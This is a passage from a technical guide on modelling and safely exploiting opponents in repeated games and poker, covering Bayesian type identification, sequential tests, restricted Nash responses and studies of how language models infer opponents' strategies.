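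Technical faults can make a model look like a type it isn't. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 often used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded these empty answers as defections, which affected 78 percent of the model's moves. Anyone who built a list of opponent types from those records would have included a habitual defector. But if the software on a live server also treats an empty answer as a defection, the other player really does face a defector, so test games should use the same time and length limits as the match.

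Together, such differences can have a large effect on how a model plays. GPT-5-mini cooperated 6 percent of the time in Affonso's games, where the prompt stated the number of rounds. It was also one of seven models in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma, which hid the number of rounds and let players make promises. Overall cooperation there stayed at about 89 percent or higher, and GPT-5-mini made nearly a fifth of the usable moves. It must therefore have cooperated in more than a third of its rounds, even if every other model always cooperated.

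The two experiments differed in opponents and in the mix of games, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompt alone. But it is large enough to change a player's opening move. In a ten-round game with the standard payoffs, cooperating first is the better choice if more than about 7 percent of opponents return cooperation until the last round and the rest always defect. A player who used GPT-5-mini's 6 percent as an estimate of that share would defect from the start, while one who had seen only the other experiment would cooperate.

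## Telling opponent types apart from their play

A prior based on other experiments can be badly wrong for a particular opponent, as the two records of GPT-5-mini's play showed. The moves in the match itself can correct it. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat each opponent type as a program that takes the moves so far and gives a probability for each possible next move. A type can therefore be a simple script or a learner. The player then follows four steps:

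1. List the candidate types and give each a prior probability.
2. Before each round, work out how likely each type is to choose each move.
3. After seeing the move, update the types' probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. Choose the next move that does best on average over the types, and repeat.

### How many rounds it takes

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, gave language models a simple version of this problem. The opponent was one of two fixed types. One type chose action A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63, regardless of earlier play, and both otherwise chose B.

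Suppose one type plays A 63 percent of the time, the other plays A 28 percent of the time, and the two are equally likely at first. Each A multiplies the odds in favor of the 63 percent type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72, which roughly halves them. After the moves A, B, A, A, the odds are 5.9 to 1, so the posterior probability of the 63 percent type is 85 percent.

Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums, which makes it easy to estimate how long identification takes. An A adds 0.81 to the logarithm of the odds and a B subtracts 0.67. Against the 63 percent type, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.63 × 0.81 − 0.37 × 0.67, or about 0.265, a round. A posterior of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, which have a logarithm of 2.94, so reaching it takes about 11 rounds. Against the 28 percent type, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.252 a round, so reaching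 the same confidence takes just under 12 rounds.

The number of rounds needed to tell the types apart varies a lot between matches. The 63 percent type opens with four A's in a row in 16 percent of matches, which is enough to push the odds past 19 to 1. But about 12 percent of matches are still undecided after 20 rounds.

The number of rounds needed to tell types apart grows quickly as the types become more alike. In every row of this table, one type chooses A 63 percent of the time.

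| How often the other type chooses A | Average rounds to reach 19 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 28% | 11 or 12 |
| 45.5% | 47 |
| 53% | 143 |
| 58% | 560 |
| 62% | 13,800 |

Halving the difference between two types makes it take about four times as long to tell them apart. In a ten-round game, a player can distinguish a habitual cooperator from a habitual defector, but is unlikely to be able to distinguish an opponent who cooperates 53 percent of the time from one who cooperates 63 percent of the time.

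Types are easier to tell apart in situations where they behave very differently. Another prompt by Sobotka and colleagues has red and blue rounds. One type chooses A in 82 percent of red rounds and 50 percent of blue ones, while the other chooses it in 5 percent of red rounds and 80 percent of blue ones. A red round gives seven to nine times as much evidence as a blue one, so a player who counted only the overall share of A's would lose most of the evidence.

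### When the evidence is enough

How sure a player needs to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose the two original types play matching pennies, with A as heads. The matching player should show heads if the opponent is more likely than not to do so, which requires a posterior above 63 percent for the 63 percent type. Seeing A once raises that posterior from 50 to 69 percent. Against a fixed opponent, the player can therefore show heads after one round and switch later if further play favors the other type.

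The player can choose a strategy without deciding which type it faces. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) proves that a strategy earns the same against a mixture of possible opponents as against the average of those opponents' strategies, so for a single play of a game the player needs only that average. Stronger evidence is worth waiting for when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as ending cooperation with a partner who never forgives.

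The posterior can also strongly favor a wrong type if the true type isn't on the list. Suppose an opponent chooses A in 48 of 100 rounds. The odds are then 74 to 1 for the 63 percent type over the 28 percent type, but only because the 28 percent type fits even worse. A 63 percent type would choose A 48 times or fewer in only about 2 matches in 1,000.

One remedy is to add a catch-all type that chooses at random. If its prior is 1 percent and the other two types share the rest equally, its posterior is 66 percent. Another remedy is to test whether a type fits at all. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht, 2019) presents a test that runs during play and learns how much a correct hypothesis's score would vary by chance.

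### Strategic players who imitate

All of these calculations work only if the types make different moves. If a strategic player copies a commitment type exactly, every move has the same probability under both, so the odds between them never change, and more data or a better statistical test can't help.

Suppose 10 percent of opponents play tit-for-tat, 20 percent are strategic players imitating it, and 70 percent always defect. If an opponent cooperates in the first round, it isn't a defector, and there is a one-in-three chance that it plays tit-for-tat. Two hundred more rounds of cooperation don't change that chance, because the imitators cooperate too.

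The two types start to play differently when one no longer gains by imitating the other, which is often near the end of the game. In the chain-store example with 100 entrants, only a fight with the last one would prove that the store was strong, and by then the information would have little value to anyone in that game.

An opponent may also imitate a weak type as a trap. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts very conservatively and turns aggressive once others begin to exploit this. A player who sees only the conservative phase cannot tell whether the opponent usually plays that way or is setting a trap.

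Records of how earlier matches ended can therefore be more informative than long records of how they began. By the earlier estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in 57 percent of last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 1.6 percent, so seeing an opponent cooperate in a single last round multiplies the odds that it is Claude rather than Gemini by about 36. But a strategic player who knows that others will see how its matches end has a reason to imitate a cooperative type in the last round too.

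### Testing whether an opponent adapts

Even a fixed opponent such as tit-for-tat changes its moves in reply to the player's, so to detect a change in strategy, the player has to check whether the opponent now responds differently to the same recent events. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) distinguishes opponents that never change their strategy, those that change it only slightly each round, and those that may switch abruptly. Slow change is the hardest to detect, because the old and new strategies are nearly the same over any short stretch.

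The learning algorithm *AWESOME* splits play into blocks and compares how often the opponent chose each action in consecutive blocks. If any frequency changes by more than a set margin, the algorithm stops treating the opponent as fixed. This test can miss an adaptive opponent whose play is steady because the player's own behavior hasn't changed. It can also mistake tit-for-tat for an adaptive opponent if the player's behavior has changed.

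A probe deals with both problems. The player changes its own behavior, then compares how the opponent responds to the same recent moves before and after the change.

The matching pennies bot shows heads 60 percent of the time. Suppose the matching player has been showing heads half the time and switches to 80 percent. If the bot is fixed, the player now earns an average of 0.12 points a round. If the opponent adapts, it will show heads less often. The table shows how much the player loses by starting with even odds that the opponent has changed and waiting until those odds reach 19 to 1.

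| Opponent's new share of heads | Rounds to reach 19 to 1 | Loss per round | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 36 | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| 0% | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |

A stronger reaction lowers the player's payoff more per round, but the player notices it sooner, so the total loss stays small. In practice the player doesn't know the new share in advance and needs somewhat more evidence than this.

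The opponent also needs time to notice the probe. By the same calculation, the opponent needs about 15 rounds to conclude that the player has moved from 50 to 80 percent heads. A careful learner might not respond within ten rounds and so could look fixed. The probe therefore has to be long enough for the slowest learner the player is worried about to respond.

Testing an opponent's willingness to cooperate can destroy that willingness. Suppose the player has 20 rounds left, with Row and Column's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and defects once before returning to cooperation to see what happens. The figures compare this with cooperating in all 20 rounds.

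| Opponent | Effect of the probe on the player's total |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1.5 |
| Grim trigger (never forgives) | −20.5 |
| Always cooperates, so the player exploits it afterwards | +9.5 |

If these types make up 70, 10 and 20 percent of opponents, the probe loses 1.2 points on average. If the shares are 65, 5 and 30 percent, it gains 0.85 points. Probing is worthwhile only if knowing the opponent's type improves later choices by more than the points the probe gives up.

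In games with private information, the player may have to risk a loss to see the evidence that distinguishes opponent types. In a small poker game that Ganzfried and Sun analyze, the opponent holds a king or a jack, the player holds a queen, and the opponent can bet $10. An opponent who bets only with kings and one who bets half the time with either card both bet in half of all hands. The player could tell them apart by calling and seeing the card, but against the first opponent each call loses $10 more than folding.

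If both sides are learning about each other, even well-chosen probes may not be enough to identify an opponent's type. Albrecht and colleagues review results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young showing that, in some games, players can't predict each other correctly while also playing optimally given their predictions.

### Checking after every round

A player who checks after every round whether an opponent is adapting raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the player runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 19 percent. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is typically certain to get a false alarm.

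A player can use a running likelihood ratio to test an assumed rule for the opponent after every move. For each move the opponent makes, the player divides its probability under an alternative rule by its probability under the assumed rule, then multiplies these ratios together. If the assumed rule is correct, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the player checks it.

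*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares such a number to a gambler's winnings in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and has no edge has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), this is the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test without its lower limit for accepting the assumed rule.

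Sequential tests can also save time. Ramdas and Wang consider a coin that lands heads either 50 or 60 percent of the time. A test of fixed length needs 280 flips to keep both kinds of error at 5 percent. By the calculation used for the two types above, a sequential test that stops when the ratio reaches 20 or 1/20 needs fewer than 150 flips on average.

If the two types are fully specified and equally likely beforehand, the running ratio equals the posterior odds. Stopping at 19 to 1 in either direction picks the wrong type in about 4 percent of matches. But *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* warns that the choice of when to stop leaves Bayesian evidence unaffected only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. If the alternative is vague, the player can average the likelihoods of several specific alternatives, using weights chosen before the match.

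A player can wait until fixed times to check its belief about an opponent. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) describes a test at the end of each block of rounds that compares the best explanation of the opponent's moves with the best one consistent with the player's current belief. The test doesn't require knowing the opponent's payoffs, and with long enough blocks, the player can make it as rare as it wants to reject a correct belief or keep a wrong one. But an opponent who switches strategy early in a long block can profit until the block ends.

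In a two-player zero-sum game, the player can stay safe while gathering evidence by playing an equilibrium strategy. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a method that does this for a set number of rounds and then applies two tests to the opponent's moves. The first compares the frequencies of the moves with equilibrium play, and the second checks their order for patterns. An opponent that strictly alternates heads and tails is completely predictable, but only the second test detects it. If the opponent passes both tests, the player stays with the equilibrium strategy.

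### How well language models identify opponents

Sobotka and colleagues tested three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a version of poker, a word game in which one player has a hidden identity, and repeated two-action games against fixed opponents. In the two-action games, the researchers prompted the models to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

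The researchers asked each model what it had worked out about its opponent, and also trained simple linear predictors to read the answer from the model's internal activity just before it chose a move. The predictors were more accurate than the model's stated answer in four of five tasks. For the fifth, guessing a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the internal activity.

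In the larger models, the predictors identified the right type more than 75 percent of the time on problems like the one with 0.28 and 0.63. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when the types' strategies also depended on whether a round was red or blue. The models' beliefs became less responsive over time. Early changes in the internal estimates were about as large as Bayes' rule requires, but by round 10 the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

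The models' play also made poor use of the information in their internal activity. In about 95 percent of two-action games, the best reply to the belief read from that activity would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90 percent when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best.

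This doesn't prove that the models held a clear belief and ignored it, since a predictor can find information that the model never uses in that form. But the same gap appeared when the researchers calculated the best reply to the beliefs the models stated. Requiring an immediate answer probably made the gap larger. In further tests, when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason before answering, they stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias, and their updating got worse more slowly. Without such reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini could have done better by following its stated beliefs in 8.5 percent of two-action games and 28 percent of three-action games.

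Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 against adaptive opponents in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were programs that predicted the other player's next choice from its past choices. Some also modelled how the other player was learning about them. Because the researchers had written each program's rule, they knew its exact beliefs in every round.

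In one experiment, GPT-5.4 looked at recorded matches, predicted the opponent's next move and chose its own. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (67 percent) when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 52 of 54 (96 percent) when the researchers supplied the correct belief. The typical error in its predictions fell from 21 to 12 percentage points.

In a larger set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs were off by about 16 points, while always answering 50 percent would have been off by 11. The recorded moves contained useful information, because a separate predictor forecast the opponent's next move with a typical error of 14 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4. The predictor had the advantage of training on similar matches with these programs.

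The improvement from 67 to 96 percent comes from only six matches, and GPT-5.4 may have needed very little reasoning for it. A seeker who knows that the hider expects it to look on the left can simply look on the right. Xie and colleagues point out that such simple rules can produce the same choices as a real model of the opponent. Still, in this experiment the model used a correct belief much more reliably than it formed one.

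Neither study tested any of the strongest models now available, so the error rates may be out of date. Training can also help. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains a language model to update its beliefs in a separate step, rewarding it when those beliefs predict what happens next. The trained agents formed more accurate beliefs and outperformed the comparison agents at bargaining and a simple form of poker.

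Someone building an agent can also have ordinary code do the counting and apply Bayes' rule, then give the model the result. That should help if the model is like GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek. It may not be enough for weaker models, because Sobotka and colleagues found that putting the decoded beliefs in the prompt didn't consistently raise the open models' payoffs. If the game's payoff table is known, the code can also calculate the best reply.

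## Exploiting a weak opponent safely in zero-sum games

A player with a good estimate of how an opponent plays still has to decide how far to act on that estimate. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, played for one point a round, seems to play rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Always playing paper against this opponent wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, so it earns 0.1 points a round on average. The equilibrium strategy, which plays all three moves equally often, earns an average of zero against any opponent.

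An opponent who notices that a player always chooses paper can switch to scissors and win every round. If the chance of facing such an opponent is c, always playing paper scores an average of 0.1 × (1 − c) − c per round, which is above zero only if c is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. A larger weakness justifies more risk. Against an opponent who plays rock 60 percent of the time and the other moves 20 percent each, paper scores an average of 0.4 per round, so always playing it has a positive expected score as long as c is below 2/7, or about 29 percent.

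A cautious player might play paper with probability m each round and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This earns 0.1 × m from the biased opponent and loses m to the punisher. With m = 0.2, the player gains 0.02 or loses 0.2. A smaller m reduces both the gain and the loss, but the loss is always ten times the gain, so the threshold stays at 1/11.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that in matching pennies, no strategy can improve on the trade-off between gaining when a belief about the opponent is right and losing when it is wrong. Suppose a player believes that the opponent always shows heads, and shows heads itself with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ measures its trust in the belief. If the belief is right, the player earns λ out of a possible 1, a shortfall of 1 − λ. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the player loses λ when it could have won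 1, a shortfall of 1 + λ. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

### A better compromise than a coin flip

Because rock-paper-scissors has a third move, the player can improve on the coin flip, which makes paper more likely by taking probability equally from rock and scissors. Scissors loses an average of 0.1 a round to the biased opponent, while rock breaks even against it and also beats the punisher's scissors. The player should therefore take the extra probability for paper from scissors alone.

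| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Gain from the biased opponent | Worst-case loss | Pays if the chance of a punisher is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (coin flip with m = 1/3) | 0.033 | 0.333 | 1/11 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 1/6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 1/11 |

Mixing paper and rock, and never playing scissors, doubles the gain for the same risk. If the chance of facing a punisher is exactly 1/11, always playing paper earns nothing on average, but playing paper two thirds of the time and rock the rest earns 0.03 a round.

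McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed that a player set a limit, ε, on its own exploitability and pick the strategy within that limit that earns most against its model of the opponent. With ε = 1/3, this gives the middle row of the table. Calculating the strategy directly becomes too slow even in games of moderate size, and had only been practical for rock-paper-scissors.

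The restricted Nash response gets the same kind of strategy by solving a modified game. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced it in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. It has three steps:

1. The player writes down a model of the opponent and chooses a probability p that the opponent follows it.
2. It sets up a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. The opponent knows which case applies, but the player does not.
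3. It finds an equilibrium of this modified game and uses its own side of that equilibrium.

This gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy if p is 0 and a best response to the model if p is 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player should mix all three moves equally if p is below 5/6, always play paper if p is above 20/21, and use the middle row of the table for values in between. At p = 0.9, an opponent who is free to choose plays paper 37 percent of the time and scissors 63 percent. That makes rock and paper equally good for the player, who earns about 0.027 a round overall.

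Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. A player can therefore calculate the response for several values of p and pick one whose worst case it can accept. The player can also set p to an estimate of how often the opponent follows the model. If the opponent is an updated version of a known program, for instance, the player might guess that it plays 75 percent of hands as before and set p to 0.75.

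### Results in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they used a simplified version that treats similar hands as the same. They modeled seven poker programs by counting their actions, typically over 5 million hands. For each program they calculated an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 units. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750 units.

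The table shows winnings for four of the seven programs. In each cell, the first number is the result against that row's program, and the second is the average against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium player.

| Intended opponent | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170; −142 | 582; 78 | 93; 56 |
| A80 | 1,048; −148 | 293; 46 | 41; 56 |
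| PsOpti4 | 137; −129 | 85; 43 | 36; 56 |
| S1399 | 118; −11 | 112; 58 | 68; 56 |

The best response to A60, a very weak program, won nearly three times what a player loses by always folding, but it lost to every other opponent. The restricted response won only about a quarter as much from A60, which was still six times what near-equilibrium play won. The restricted response also won on average against all opponents.

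The restricted responses to A80 and PsOpti4 averaged less than near-equilibrium play, so a player that doesn't know which program it faces gains nothing by picking one of them at random. They are useful once the player has some evidence about the opponent. In matches of 1,000 hands, Johanson and colleagues let a learning algorithm switch between four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. Against two programs they had not used to build these strategies, switching between restricted responses won more than near-equilibrium play, while switching between best responses did badly.

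### Trusting the model only where there is data

Using a single value of p means trusting every part of the model equally, even though a player may have seen an opponent's first bet ten thousand times and its reply to a third raise only twice. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that restricted Nash responses can perform very badly in such cases.

The opponent was Orange, an overly aggressive but fairly strong poker program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response easier to exploit and worse against Orange. Even with a million games, responses with high values of p fitted the model too closely and did worse against the real program. The model also defaulted to calling in any situation where Orange had not been observed. Records of Orange playing itself were useless because they left out every situation that Orange avoids.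 The method worked only with games against a program that called or raised at random and never folded, which forced Orange into many more situations.

Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability for each decision point. In one version, if the player has seen the opponent act there n times, the probability is n/(n + 1) times a maximum that the player chooses. With a maximum of 1, one observation gives 50 percent and nine give 90 percent. With none, the probability is zero, so the player prepares for the worst reply there instead of assuming a call.

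This formula resembles the earlier method of adding imaginary games to a language model's record. The data-biased response in effect lets a hostile opponent choose one imaginary observation at each decision point, which matters a lot after two real observations but hardly at all after a thousand.

Against Orange, data-biased responses that relied little on thin data did not overfit the model, and they still worked when the data came from Orange playing itself. With only 100 or 1,000 games, they gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, as long as the maximum was below 1.

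### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All of these methods accept some risk of earning less than the game value. *Safe opponent exploitation*, by Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), shows how a player can sometimes exploit an opponent over a repeated game while still earning at least the game value on average. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), researchers had previously conjectured that this was impossible.

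The method depends on gifts, which are moves by the opponent that lose against an equilibrium strategy. The player starts with equilibrium play and keeps a running total of how much it has gained from these gifts. It may then use strategies that risk no more than this total (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*).

Points won by luck don't count as gifts, so a player can't safely risk them. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player mixes equally in the first round and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows this plan can play scissors after losing the first round and win the point back. The player's expected total is then zero if it won or drew the first round and −1 if it lost, which gives −1/3 overall for the two rounds.

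Plain rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts. Rock, paper and scissors all earn zero on average against a player who mixes equally, so even an opponent who always plays rock gives nothing away. The player could exploit this habit only by departing from equal mixing, which isn't safe with an empty budget.

A small change to the game creates gifts. Suppose the opponent is a program that sometimes fails to answer in time and forfeits one point. Each timeout is a gift of one point, because the opponent loses that point regardless of what the player chose. After three timeouts, the player can switch to always playing paper. The player's budget then rises by 1 when the opponent plays rock and falls by 1 when the opponent plays scissors.

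If the opponent is a punisher, the player loses the three points and goes back to equal mixing, no worse off than if it had mixed equally throughout a game without timeouts. If the opponent really does play rock 40 percent of the time and there are no more timeouts, the player has a 42 percent chance of eventually losing its budget to bad luck. Otherwise it can keep exploiting the opponent for the rest of the match. Starting with ten points instead of three lowers the chance of running out to about 6 percent.

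Poker opponents can give many gifts, such as folding a hand that can't lose. But the player rarely sees the cards an opponent folded, so to stay safe it can count only the smallest mistake consistent with what it saw.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

A recent algorithm checks the worst case of every strategy just before playing it. Li and Huang (2026) describe it in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* and test it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and raises of 2 and 4 chips. The player sets a budget for its exploitability, here 0.15 chips a hand. It starts with equilibrium play, and at six points in an 800-hand match it goes through five steps:

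1. **Detect deviations.** The algorithm groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group. For each action it calculates a range of plausible frequencies that allows for repeated checking. It flags an action only if the whole range is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of any false flag during a match is at most about 5 percent.
2. **Build a cautious model.** For each flagged action, the algorithm assumes the smallest deviation within the range. If equilibrium play would raise 10 percent of the time and the range is 25 to 45 percent, the model raises 15 points more often than equilibrium play. Everywhere else, the model plays the equilibrium strategy.
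3. **Solve.** The algorithm calculates a restricted response to this model, in which the opponent follows the model with probability p at each decision.
4. **Compute the worst case.** It works out how much the best possible opponent would win from the complete new strategy, without using the model at all.
5. **Deploy only within budget.** If the worst case exceeds the budget, the algorithm discards the strategy and uses a lower p. If it doesn't, the algorithm can try a higher p, up to two steps at a time.

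The algorithm then plays the approved strategy unchanged until the next check. Because the fourth step allows for every possible opponent, the loss limit holds even if the model is completely wrong. Mistakes in the first two steps can make the strategy earn too little, but they can't make it lose more than the limit.

This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. A budget of 0.15 chips a hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas a player who risks only gifts expects to finish with at least the game value. But Li and Huang's player can start exploiting an opponent before receiving any gifts.

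They tested it against 24 scripted opponents. Half played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from it in all their decisions. Gains are measured in chips per hand above the game value, over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
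| Equilibrium play with test hands, then a full best response if winnings confirm a weakness | 0.034 | 11 | Not limited |
| Coin flip between equilibrium play and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's algorithm | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The coin flip earned slightly more than the algorithm but was almost 14 times as exploitable, a much larger difference than in rock-paper-scissors. Half the time it played a best response to the model, and a best response can be extremely exploitable even when the model is close to equilibrium.

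Li and Huang emphasize that their algorithm earned about six times as much as the method that waits for confirmed winnings. But it earned only slightly more than the simpler method of fixing p at 0.5, which also happened to stay within the budget. When p was fixed at 0.7, the simpler method's exploitability rose to 0.248 in a test on six of the opponents, so the check matters when nobody knows in advance which p is safe. Every method with limited risk won only a modest share of what was possible. The algorithm won about 18 percent of what a player who knew each opponent's exact strategy could have won.

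The pattern was similar in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The algorithm earned 0.181 a hand, compared with 0.031 for the method that waits for confirmed winnings. Twelve other opponents were trained rather than scripted and played close to equilibrium. The algorithm gained from 11 of them, but only 0.0065 a hand on average.

### Opponents who feign a weakness

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can feign a weakness as bait by playing rock 40 percent of the time, without lowering its expected score against a player who picks each move with equal probability.

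Suppose the player has switched to always playing paper and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the opponent now always plays scissors. Each consecutive scissors multiplies the odds that the opponent has switched by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so the odds pass 19 to 1 after seven. By then the player has lost 7 points, as much as it would earn in 70 rounds against an opponent who really had the weakness. An opponent who plays scissors only somewhat more often would take longer to detect.

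With the gift method, an opponent trying to bait the player has to give points away before the player will risk any. A fixed budget instead limits how much the opponent can win after the bait has worked. Li and Huang tested a budget against an opponent that first deviated strongly from equilibrium and then played the best response to whatever the player was doing. Their algorithm lost 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 chips over 800 hands. The same system without a budget lost 1.25 chips a hand, or about 1,000 in total.

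Another opponent knew the player's strategy and played a best response in every hand. The algorithm's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly as its check had predicted, while the version without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand. A third opponent played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. The algorithm didn't react in time, so it gained nothing but took no risk. Such audits covered 36,000 hands across Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it and Liar's Dice. No expected loss exceeded the calculated limit by more than a small allowance for rounding in the solver.

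These figures are expected losses, averaged over the luck of the cards, so a player could still lose far more than the budget in a single unlucky hand.

### Too little evidence

A careful exploiter often can't confirm that the opponent has a weakness. Li and Huang estimate that their algorithm needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium 10 percent. An 800-hand match provided 40 to 155 observations for each group of situations. With detection settings meant for long matches, the algorithm acted against only 1 of the 12 opponents that deviated slightly within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000.

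The larger version of Leduc hold'em, with ten cards, was harder. The algorithm faced 12 opponents that deviated slightly, and it confirmed a weakness in none of them within 800 hands and in four of them within 5,000. Over the longer matches it gained an average of 0.007 chips a hand, while best responses would have earned 0.38.

A big mistake can also go undetected if the opponent rarely gets the chance to make it. Three opponents in the larger game played perfectly except in one uncommon situation, where their errors were worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. In 800 hands, the algorithm gained nothing from any of the three.

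A player with a short list of likely opponent types can identify the opponent's type much faster. By the earlier calculation for telling two types apart, reaching odds of 19 to 1 for a 28 percent type over a 10 percent type takes about 23 observations on average. Li and Huang's detector needs over forty times as many because it isn't testing for a specific alternative, monitors 30 frequencies at once and ignores deviations smaller than 10 points.

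The list may leave out the true type. But the worst-case check doesn't depend on how the player arrived at its model, so a player could use a list of types to form a model quickly and the check to limit the loss if the list is wrong. The drawback is that the player would act on a wrong model in more matches, losing up to its budget in each.

### Wrong models

Ganzfried and Sun list several innocent reasons why a model of an opponent may be wrong. The opponent may be improving, a small sample may be misleading, or a run of bad cards may have made an ordinary player look timid. A player who notices that others think they are timid may then start to bluff, without having planned a trap.

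How much an error in the model matters depends on its size. Ganzfried and Sun show that if no probability in the model is off by more than δ, the payoff of any strategy differs from its predicted value by at most δ times the number of actions times the largest possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, errors of up to 2 percentage points can change the payoff by at most 0.06, so always playing paper would still earn at least 0.04 from the biased opponent. They argue that guarding against an opponent who plays the best counter-strategy, as the restricted Nash response does, is too cautious for a player who is fairly sure of its model.

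The poker results give some support to both sides. The best response to S1399 beat S1239, a nearly identical program, by 75 units, but that was 30 percent less than the 106 units won by the best response to S1239 itself. When the programs were less alike, the best response to one mostly lost to the other. A player can tolerate small errors if it can be sure they are small, but that is hard to know in games with hidden cards. Ganzfried (2025) notes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modeling has so far had quite limited success in such games.

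### Games too large to check

Li and Huang's check is exact because their games are small. In Leduc hold'em, working out the worst case takes about 3 milliseconds, while calculating the strategy takes more than 6 seconds. But Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that the standard method has to go through the whole game. This becomes a problem in very large games. A player can check a simplified version instead, but the strategy's exploitability may be different in the full game.

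Programs for large games usually search only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Milec and colleagues point out that programs normally make these estimates by assuming perfect play from then on, so one that searches five moves ahead can't plan for a mistake the opponent will make on the sixth. In their method, each player chooses from a small set of complete strategies at the point where the search stops, and the opponent's set includes the model of how it plays. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the gain against opponents whose mistakes came beyond the moves searched.

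The equilibrium strategy that a player falls back on is also only approximate in large games, and may itself be exploitable. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the player more exploitable than it already was.

When there is no game tree to search, a player can train an opponent to look for the player's own weaknesses. Shen and How (2022) do this in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, where two programs control different joints of one simulated robot and try to move it in opposite directions. While the first program adapts to its opponent, a second opponent trains to exploit the changes. To keep the first program from adapting too narrowly, Shen and How train it against a model of its opponent that stays close to a varied group of earlier opponents.

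Training an attacker can prove that a strategy is exploitable but not that it is safe, because a better attacker might succeed where the first one failed. For example, in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their attacker won more than 97 percent of its games even though it did not play Go well in general. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

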